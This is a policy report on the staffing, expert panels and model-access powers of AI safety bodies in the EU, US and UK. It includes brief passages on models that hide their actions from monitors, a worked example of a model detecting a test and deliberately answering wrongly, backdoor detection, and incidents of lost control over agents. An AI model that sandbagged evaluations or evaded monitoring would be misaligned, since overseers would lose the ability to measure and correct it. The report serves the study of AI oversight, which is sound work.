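| $5 million | 12 | 10–11 | 7–8 |

Even in the first row, a centre that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, hidden backdoors and Chinese models has about three evaluators for each subject. In the last row it has one or two, so one resignation could end its work on a subject.

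The flat salary is crude because it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. But the figure of 22 posts falls within the 20 to 30 employees that the America First Policy Institute counted. British spending gives a similar figure. UK AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, divided by 250 people, is about $356,000 per person, including all costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people in all.

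### Why the posts are hard to fill

A bigger budget doesn't help if suitable people won't take the jobs. In 2025 the AI Office advertised posts at the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission can't do much to close this gap because its pay scales are rigid.

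Its staff must also be EU citizens. It faces pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that Europe has few such experts, and that those who stay in Europe often prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

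These obstacles compound. Suppose 100 people in the world could do a certain job and would consider working for a government. If 30 of them have an EU passport and would live in Brussels, a third of those accept the salary, and half of the rest are still available when the offer comes, five remain. An instant offer would raise that to ten. Dropping the passport and location requirements but keeping the delay would raise it to about 17. Faster hiring would help, but in this example the Office would gain more from a wider choice of candidates.

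The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI. The Commission also hired 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in 2024. But at least two staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

UK AISI avoids several of these constraints. It can pay more than usual civil service rates, and it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that it has also piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight.

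In the same article, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes obstacles that remain. These include rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance, which can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions. The institute can therefore hire a foreign specialist in biological weapons who can't attend the meeting where that knowledge matters most. Wallich also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills, presumably because an anonymous form hides the published work on which a specialist's reputation rests.

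US law already lets agencies skip many of the usual procedures when they hire for technical AI roles. The America First Policy Institute says this makes it easier to select candidates but doesn't attract them. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and total pay including bonuses normally can't exceed $250,600. By the think tank's figures, the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. A recruit from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost an early employee of a successful company more than the lost salary. The government can exceed the pay cap for posts it designates as critical, and the think tank wants it to do so for AI.

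Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That is a realistic response to the pay gap, since someone may accept a lower salary for two years but not for twenty. But if everyone stayed for two years, a centre with 22 posts would have to replace 11 people every year. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, this turnover would probably be damaging, because good testers would take much of their knowledge of the centre's own methods with them.

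### Bought-in and borrowed expertise

An office that can't hire enough specialists can pay outside experts to do the work. Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the AI Act, the AI Office may appoint independent experts, including members of the EU Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Christoph adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Even when it contracts out the work, the Office therefore relies on a small pool of people whom other governments and the companies also want to hire.

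The American cost model also includes contracts, but they account for only about $850,000 of a $10 million budget. That would pay for two or three outside specialists if each costs as much as a federal employee.

Contractors also bring conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI promote independent firms that vet their safety practices, but according to the Associated Press, the two companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations. A firm that wants a contract from OpenAI may be reluctant to embarrass it while working for the Office. The Office can reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to disclose their clients, but banning evaluators who work for AI companies might exclude most of the people who know how to run the tests.

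Other public bodies are a second source of help. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. In the US, the Institute for Progress expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests that require knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is sensible, because a small centre shouldn't employ its own nuclear weapons designers. The think tank considers staff loans from universities and other agencies too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal centre. Loans from other agencies also don't necessarily add to the government's capacity, since the lending agency has to do without the person.

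As Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies, outside help of either kind is least useful to an office where nobody could have run the test, even though that office needs the help most.

### Estimates of what would be enough

The Institute for Progress's estimate is the most transparent, because readers can change any number they disagree with and recalculate the result. The institute listed the tasks that the Trump administration had given the centre, estimated the staff each would need, and checked the result against UK AISI's staffing and interviews with people at leading evaluation organisations. It estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do every task on the list would cost $84 million. By the same arithmetic as above, those sums would pay for about 57 and 185 posts. The method depends on judgments about how many people each task needs, and the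 interviewees may benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo estimates that the enlarged centre it proposes would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The centre would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, so its annual cost would be $840,000 to $1 million for each of them. That is well over twice the $350,000 in the other model, but it also covers support staff, secure computing and an emergency service for the President. The author wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time fellowship for people who want to turn their ideas into policy. It is best read as a proposal for a more ambitious institution, and it doesn't show that the present centre needs this much money to do its current job.

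Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill to write the centre into law, told the July hearing that it would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", but offered no calculation. He had earlier proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. The bill still provides $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The America First Policy Institute asks for $50–100 million, mainly so that the centre can follow China's progress and help American companies compete.

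The three think tanks' estimates of around $80–100 million aren't independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. All three use UK AISI, whose budget is about $81 million a year, as a point of comparison, and their agreement partly reflects the fact that Britain set up its institute first. It also doesn't show whether $81 million is enough for Britain. Scaling by government spending would give a very different figure. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain devotes to its institute.

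OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that expects to be tested may prefer a competent tester to a slow one, and a voluntary federal centre to binding rules. OpenAI's request is therefore weak evidence of how large the centre should be, but it shows that the industry's critics aren't the only ones asking for more funding.

The European estimates are of staff numbers. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act, called for at least 200 staff in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. He did not publish a calculation to support that figure. The two units had 71 people in August 2026. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, they will have about 111, a little over half the minimum Voss wanted.

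The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the figure but does not explain how Pour Demain reached it. It is easily confused with the 160 staff that the whole AI Office would have had by the end of 2025 if it had filled its 35 planned vacancies. Having 111 supervisors would meet about 70 per cent of Pour Demain's recommended minimum, assuming that the two figures count roughly the same jobs.

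Both European estimates may already be out of date. In July 2026, an amendment to the AI Act gave the Office sole supervision of many AI systems built by the company that also makes the underlying model, so it now has to supervise products as well as models. The requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic came a month later. None of the estimates is based on the number of models companies release or the hours a proper evaluation takes. An estimate based on these would be more useful, because officials could update it when companies release more models or tests become more expensive.

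### Skill, turnover and influence

A staff table counts two people on the same grade equally, whatever their skills. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecommunications policy and roaming charges. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. A unit that already has cybersecurity experts may benefit more from a head who can get a decision through the Commission than from another expert, but the staff count doesn't show whether its head has either skill.

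Published results provide some evidence of skill. Transformer reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in 2026, their safety documents listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. The same article describes the American staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. With about a tenth of the British headcount, they would find fewer weaknesses even if they were equally skilled. The companies also decide what these documents include, and the centre may have reported some findings privately.

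Headcounts also hide turnover. If ten of 40 people leave and six join, the total falls by only four, but a quarter of the original staff have gone and one person in six is new. Individual departures matter a great deal in a small centre. The three senior officials whom the White House reportedly planned to take from CAISSI would be 10 to 15 per cent of its staff. They would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA, and the centre already had no permanent director.

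The size of an office also doesn't determine whether anyone acts on its findings. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so the testing team's results can reach Downing Street through one person. Hiring fifty more evaluators wouldn't create such a route, and the institute could lose it if Leung left either job. In the US, Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have a legal duty to listen to CAISI. That would still be true if Congress gave CAISI $100 million.

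## Expert panels: what their founding rules and meeting records show

Experts who won't take a government job may still give an office a few days of their time, as the 60 members of the EU Scientific Panel do for the AI Office. On paper, they more than doubled the number of experts available to its unit of about 36 people. How much the panel adds in practice depends on who does its work, who gets paid for it and who may see a company's documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains most of the rules on this. The European Commission adopted it more than a year before naming the panel's members.

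### Selection and the nationality quota

The regulation allows up to 60 experts per two-year term, and the Commission chose the maximum. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight fields, including model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of the computing power used in training. Candidates had to prove expertise in at least one field, have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and show that their work had influenced research on AI or its effects. Hundreds applied, according to Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Qualified candidates who were not selected went on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

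Applications closed in mid-September 2025, and the Commission announced the members eight and a half months later. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's warnings from August 2025, because it would not have full investigative powers for another year. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that twelve-month period.

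The nationality quota covers the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each country should have between one and three nationals on the panel, and together their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60. The Commission may leave out a country if that country has no qualified applicant, or if including it would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

Zenner, who advises the German MEP Axel Voss, wrote before the appointments that member states had used their influence over the regulation to push for this quota. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with frontier AI. He wanted specialists who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that build them, and he complained that earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists.

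Judging by the membership list on the European Commission's page about the panel, the quota seems to have done less damage than Zenner feared. Of the 60 members, 49 come from the quota countries and 11 from elsewhere, including Canada, the US, Britain and China. The limit for outsiders was 12. Every quota country except Liechtenstein has a member, and seven have the maximum of three. The panel also includes the kind of people Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception.

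The quota is based on members' nationality, not where they work. Two of the three Italian members work at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. This helps small countries with no frontier AI laboratory, which can fill their seats with citizens who work in the field's centres abroad. But the list doesn't show whom the Commission turned down. The limit of three would have excluded the fourth-best German applicant even if that person knew more about biological weapons than anyone on the panel.

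### Independence from the companies

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also complete a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes. The declaration covers jobs, consultancies and research funding over the previous five years, current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, and relevant interests of the member's spouse, parents and children.

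A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. If Commission officials decide it amounts to a conflict, they can reject the candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafts or votes. Miles Brundage, for example, could join the panel although he worked at OpenAI until 2024, because the ban applies only to current jobs and contracts. This seems sensible, since former employees know how companies test their models and what they tend to leave out of their reports, although that knowledge gets out of date within a few years.

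The rules have some gaps. An expert with €9,000 of shares in each of ten AI companies, or €90,000 in total, could truthfully answer no to the question about investments. The expert might still think to mention the shares in answer to a final question about "other elements".

A more important gap is that the ban covers a member's own contracts but doesn't clearly cover their employer's, so it might not exclude the director of a testing organisation that earns fees from OpenAI. Members do have to state in their declaration whether their research organisation has received support from interested companies, so officials would probably find out about the fees. They would then face the same dilemma as when the Office hires outside evaluators who also work for AI companies.

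### Who does the work and who gets paid

For each task, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, after consulting the panel's chair. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, but under the Commission's regulation, the Commission makes those appointments too. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and processes requests for help from national authorities. The panel also needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure.

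The AI Office therefore helps run the body that advises it. This is useful because the secretariat knows which questions the Office needs to answer and can get a member's work to the right official. It also gives the Office a lot of influence over what the panel does.

The pay rules add to that influence. Members receive a fee only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office requested. They can start work on a warning without being asked, but the regulation provides no fee for it, so a member who worries about a model that doesn't worry the Office works on it unpaid. A professor with a university salary may not mind, but someone at a small non-profit might have to justify the time to their employer.

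Neither the regulation nor the European Commission's page on the panel gives a budget, the size of the secretariat or the number of days members should work. Members must give "the necessary effort" to their tasks, and in its call for candidates the Commission asked them to help prepare meetings, attend them regularly and comment on documents.

If each member gave two days a month, the panel would provide 1,440 working days a year, about as much as six or seven full-time staff. But this time is hard to combine. A rapporteur and two contributors would have six days a month between them, so 60 days of work would take them ten months, while four full-time evaluators could finish it in three weeks.

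### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

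If a member suspects a new model of hiding its actions from the people who monitor it, and the company's public documents don't settle the matter, the panel's rapporteur has to ask the AI Office for information, because the panel can't itself demand documents from the company. A third of the members, or 20 people, must authorise the request. It must explain why the panel can't do its task without the information, and ask for no more than the task needs.

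The Office then has two weeks to decide. If it asks for more detail, the two weeks start when it receives that detail. It can refuse, but it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request for information. The Office shares the answer only with the rapporteur and contributors, through a secure system and for a limited time.

At least 31 members must then vote for an alert. After receiving a complete alert, the Office has another two weeks to decide whether to use its powers over the company. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. Otherwise, the Office closes the alert.

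The access rule lets only three members read confidential documents, so if an alert depends on them, at least 28 others have to vote largely on their colleagues' word. The rule protects trade secrets, and companies may answer more fully when they know only three people will read the answer. But it removes much of the benefit of having 60 experts, since the specialist most likely to spot an error may not be one of the three.

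The panel can start a warning on its own initiative, but only a rapporteur can request company information, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs. Members who distrust the Office's view of a model therefore appear to need the Commission's cooperation before they can ask for documents about it.

The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for information at the start of the process, but not when it closes an alert at the end. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, but the rules don't list alerts separately, so outsiders might never learn that the panel had issued one.

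The time limits are short, but the whole process takes nine weeks if a company takes three weeks to answer and the panel takes two weeks to read the answer, draft an alert and vote. An alert based on public evidence could take about four weeks. Neither would help an official who has three weeks to advise on a release, unless the panel had started before the company announced the model.

### The panel's first six months

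The Commission's accounts of the panel up to late November 2026 mention no alert and no formal opinion. At a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel discussed recent incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Afterwards, members contributed to the AI Office's questions to two developers.

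On 18 November the chair described the panel's role to representatives of the member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later, the members held their first in-person meeting, which some joined online. The Commission reported that AI Office staff explained where they needed scientific help and invited the members to propose topics, and that the members spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their first work.

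The panel started slowly. At its October meeting, almost six months into a 24-month term, it was still choosing what to work on, and more than two months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the incident involving Hugging Face. But members did useful work within weeks of that meeting, and any confidential advice to the Office wouldn't appear in a news item. The absence of alerts is even harder to interpret. From August 2026 the Office could itself demand information from companies, so a formal warning might have told it nothing new.

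### Three other designs

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to serve in a personal capacity. The panel writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs on non-military AI to inform governments, but doesn't tell them which policies to adopt. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The secretariat provides logistics and, when the panel asks, substantive help, but it may not direct the scientific work. The UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The announcement gives no budget, staff number or expected working time, and mentions no power to obtain company records.

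The UN panel produced its first public work faster than the EU's did. The UN selected the members in February 2026, and on 21 September they published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. They found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people can keep more capable ones under control. They also distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

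The facts in the brief seem to come mainly from other people's investigations. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had published the same figures in August. The panel interpreted them and presented them to governments, which is useful but depends on what OpenAI had let the investigators see. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged experts from AI companies and government safety institutes to engage further with the panel. These experts could give the panel information that isn't in published reports.

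The UN's approach to conflicts of interest is looser than the EU's. Its panel includes Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, whom the EU's rules would exclude. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that she said "investing in fear is not that helpful" on the day the brief came out. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, criticised the same kind of rhetoric at the same event, so Barral's job may not explain her view, but a stricter rule would spare readers from having to wonder whether it does.

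Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. A team of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, writes the text, and advisers nominated by about thirty countries only comment on it. UK AISI houses the secretariat, so it bears part of the cost. The team published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The report reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Its writers have no legal right to company records, so they have the same problem with unpublished evidence as the UN panel.

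The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has the most direct route to a decision-maker because it advises the US President. President Trump set up its current version by executive order in January 2025, with at most 24 members, who serve without pay. The Energy Department provides funding and administrative support. Federal agencies must give the council scientific information when its chairs ask for it, which could include unpublished test results from CAISI.

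In 2026 the council received a request for a report on AI risks. Members appointed that March include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They can find out more about unreleased models and future chips than almost any academic can, but AI rules could cost their companies a great deal. The EU's independence rule would exclude both of them. Their financial interest would make a reassuring report from the council hard to trust and a call for strict limits unusually persuasive.

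| | Members | Support | Unpublished evidence | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Scientific Panel** | 60, with no current ties to AI providers | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | Company records, if the AI Office agrees, for up to three members per task | No opinion or alert in the Commission's accounts up to late November 2026 |
| **UN panel** | 40, including a Google DeepMind executive | UN digital technology office and two UN agencies | No stated right to company records | One thematic brief, September 2026 |
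| **International AI Safety Report** | A writing team and advisers from about thirty countries | Secretariat at UK AISI | No legal right to company records | Two full editions and two short updates |
| **President's Council** | Up to 24, including heads of technology companies | US Energy Department | Information from federal agencies | Request received in 2026 for a report on AI risks |

Three of the four bodies also share a member. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. All three benefit from his knowledge, but if they gave the same warning, a minister should not count it as three independent opinions. They also compete with each other and with his own research for his time.

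### Whether eminent members make up for a small secretariat

The best reason to think that expert panels can use technical evidence is that their members cover many fields. Walter Quattrociocchi, an Italian member of the EU panel, told Key4biz that the panel was meant to pool Europe's scientific capacity. As a rough illustration, if each expert independently has a 5 per cent chance of recognising an unfamiliar danger, the chance that at least one will recognise it is 40 per cent for a team of ten and 95 per cent for a panel of 60. The real gain is smaller because experts who read the same papers overlook the same things, but few governments could employ full-time specialists in so many fields.

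A member of the EU panel who recognises a danger still has to persuade 19 others to authorise a request for information and 30 others to support an alert. Most of those people are experts in other fields and have full-time jobs. Somebody has to collect the evidence, summarise it in a short paper, answer objections and remind people to vote. If the secretariat is too small to do this, the member has to do it in their spare time, and the panel may send no warning despite having 60 excellent scientists.

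Independence is another advantage. Panel members have other jobs, so they risk less than an official does when they tell the Commission that it has misjudged a model. The EU rules weaken this advantage somewhat, since the Commission decides on paid tasks and on whether to renew a member's term. The UN panel looks better protected, because its secretariat doesn't direct the science and nobody at the UN has to approve its findings. But no official has to respond to those findings, whereas the AI Office must decide what to do about an alert from the EU panel.

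Panels are also cheap. At an assumed fee of €500 a day, a task that took three members 20 days each would cost €30,000, and the Commission could buy ten such tasks a year for €300,000. Universities cover some of the real cost by paying the members' salaries. This arrangement works well for questions that an expert can answer mostly from existing knowledge, such as whether a test measures what its designers claim, but badly for rerunning the test, which can take weeks of uninterrupted work.

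Part-time experts without access also must rely on what companies and other investigators choose to publish. The members' reputations can hide this. A minister who hears that 40 leading scientists have studied an incident may assume that they examined the logs, when they mostly read reports by people who did.

The four bodies' records are consistent with the view that staff matter, but they can't prove it. The International AI Safety Report, which has a dedicated writing team, has published the most, and the EU panel, which relies on part-time rapporteurs, has published the least. But the report's team started more than two years earlier and was set up to publish, while the EU panel mainly advises an office that can keep the advice confidential. A fairer test would compare similar tasks within one panel, some with full-time analysts and some without.

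Until someone runs that test, the most plausible answer is that eminent members can replace staff in judging evidence but not in gathering it. A few analysts who worked only for the EU panel's rapporteurs would probably help it more than additional members would. Five analysts would provide about 1,100 working days a year, three-quarters of what all 60 members would provide at two days a month.

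## Access to models and company records: what laws and agreements allow

More analysts would help the EU panel only if those analysts could see more than companies publish. How much an evaluator can conclude about a model depends on what the developer or the law lets them examine, so access has to be assessed separately from staff and money.

### What each level of access can show

Access can be pictured as a ladder on which each rung lets an evaluator answer a question that the rungs below leave open.

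| Access | Question it helps to answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Public use of the model** | What can an ordinary user get it to do? | What it can do when it doesn't refuse |
| **Use with safeguards removed** | What can it do when nothing blocks it? | Why it fails at the remaining tasks |
| **Sight of its reasoning** | Did it lack the ability, misunderstand, or hold back? | Whether the written reasoning is how it really reached the answer |
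| **Permission to retrain it** | What could someone get out of it with further training? | Hidden behaviour that no test happens to trigger |
| **Access to its weights** | Are there signs of hidden behaviour inside the model? | How the company uses and guards it |
| **Internal documents and incident logs** | What did the company know, and what happened in real use? | Anything the company didn't record |

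*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broader categories. With *black-box* access, evaluators can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, though these may include its reasoning and answers from versions without safeguards. *Grey-box* access also lets them retrain the model and see some of the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *White-box* access gives them access to the whole model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

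Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks taken from attacks on hospital networks. The public version solves two, tries and fails at eight, and refuses the other 40. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task, so it might be able to solve between two and 42 of them, or 4 to 84 per cent. Testing through public access therefore can't support the claim that the model is unable to attack hospitals, even if the claim is true.

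The developer then supplies a version that it hasn't trained to refuse, and switches off the filters around it. This version solves 25 of the 40 refused tasks, bringing the total to 27, or 54 per cent. In six of the 23 remaining failures, its reasoning shows that it detected the test and deliberately gave a wrong answer, so those six aren't evidence of inability either. Finally, the evaluator retrains the model on similar attacks, and it solves 36 tasks, or 72 per cent. A minister should use this last figure if customers can retrain the model or someone could steal it. Otherwise it probably overstates the danger, because some of the ability may have come from the evaluator's training.

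Grey-box access also helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities can directly calculate the chance that the model will give a particular short answer.

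White-box access should help most with detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Evaluators can look for traces of a backdoor inside the model without guessing the trigger. However, the evidence for this comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for the models that most concern governments is still extrapolated from open-weight ones.

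Documents don't really belong at the top of the ladder, because an office can have them without having the model. Documents and models also provide different evidence. A full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and full access to the weights won't show that managers ignored a warning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to examine governance records and interview staff as well as test models. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident supports this second proposal, because OpenAI's agents were experimental and a test shortly before public release would have come too late.

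Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider only the lowest two feasible today. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Until that is possible, every evaluator has to take something on trust, such as the developer's word that the model under test is the one it will release. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits, but that doesn't affect this point.

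### The EU can demand access

The AI Office's powers over model makers rest on three articles of the AI Act. One of them, *Article 91* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lets the Commission demand the technical records that the Act requires companies to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, mention the possible fines and specify what it wants. Its staff can't easily specify a log that they don't know exists, so this power depends on what they know. They can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand, where they may learn what to ask for.

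Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, if a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying. The Office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without first finding the documents insufficient.

Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and to source code, but left open what further access the Office could request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles most of this. The Commission may request the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may request as much access as the company's own employees have. The access has to suit the purpose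 of the evaluation, so evaluating when a model refuses requests probably wouldn't justify a demand for the weights.

Once the European Commission has evidence, *Article 93* lets it request that a company comply with its obligations, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

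Christoph gives the maximum fine for refusing information or access as 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets it at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore have to pay €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading replies, which gives it some protection against selective reports.

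Fines take time, though. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. By then it may have replaced the model. None of the three articles lets officials enter a company's offices and copy the weights, so a determined company can delay an evaluation.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by temporarily keeping a model off the market. It needs both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so an alarming test result alone isn't enough. The Act doesn't give the Office routine access to each new model before release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, normally for at least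 20 business days. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta has not, according to Christoph.

### The US relies on agreements and an executive order

The American centre made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as reported in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and the developers may supply model versions with reduced or no safeguards.

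Because of the word "may", a developer that supplies only the public version appears to stay within its agreement, and the centre is then limited to the 4 to 84 per cent range in the hospital example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements also didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore may not learn which version the centre tested.

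Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate process for cyberattacks. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

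The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but can't work this out on its own if the threshold stays classified. The government also needs some access to the model before it can decide whether to ask for the 30 days, so the developer has to cooperate twice. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

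The American maximum of 30 days is about 21 working days, which is close to the European Code's minimum of 20. The American order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much administrative machinery it creates. The order rules out using its voluntary process to create a licence or compulsory approval, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

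### One agency as author and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Suppose the classified benchmark counts refusals as failures. A model that refuses most tasks could then fall below the threshold even though an attacker could easily get past its safeguards. The people who wrote the benchmark might have no reason to question the low score. A developer could notice the error only if the agencies shared the details.

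The criticism slightly overstates the Director's control. The order also gives the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security a role in developing the benchmarks, and the Commerce Department a consulting role. But all of them belong to the same administration, and several lack the NSA's expertise in cyberattacks. Secrecy also has an advantage, because developers can't train their models to pass a test they have never seen.

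The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would probably catch many technical errors, but they would be less useful against political pressure, since they depend on the Defense Department and would be checking one of its own agencies.

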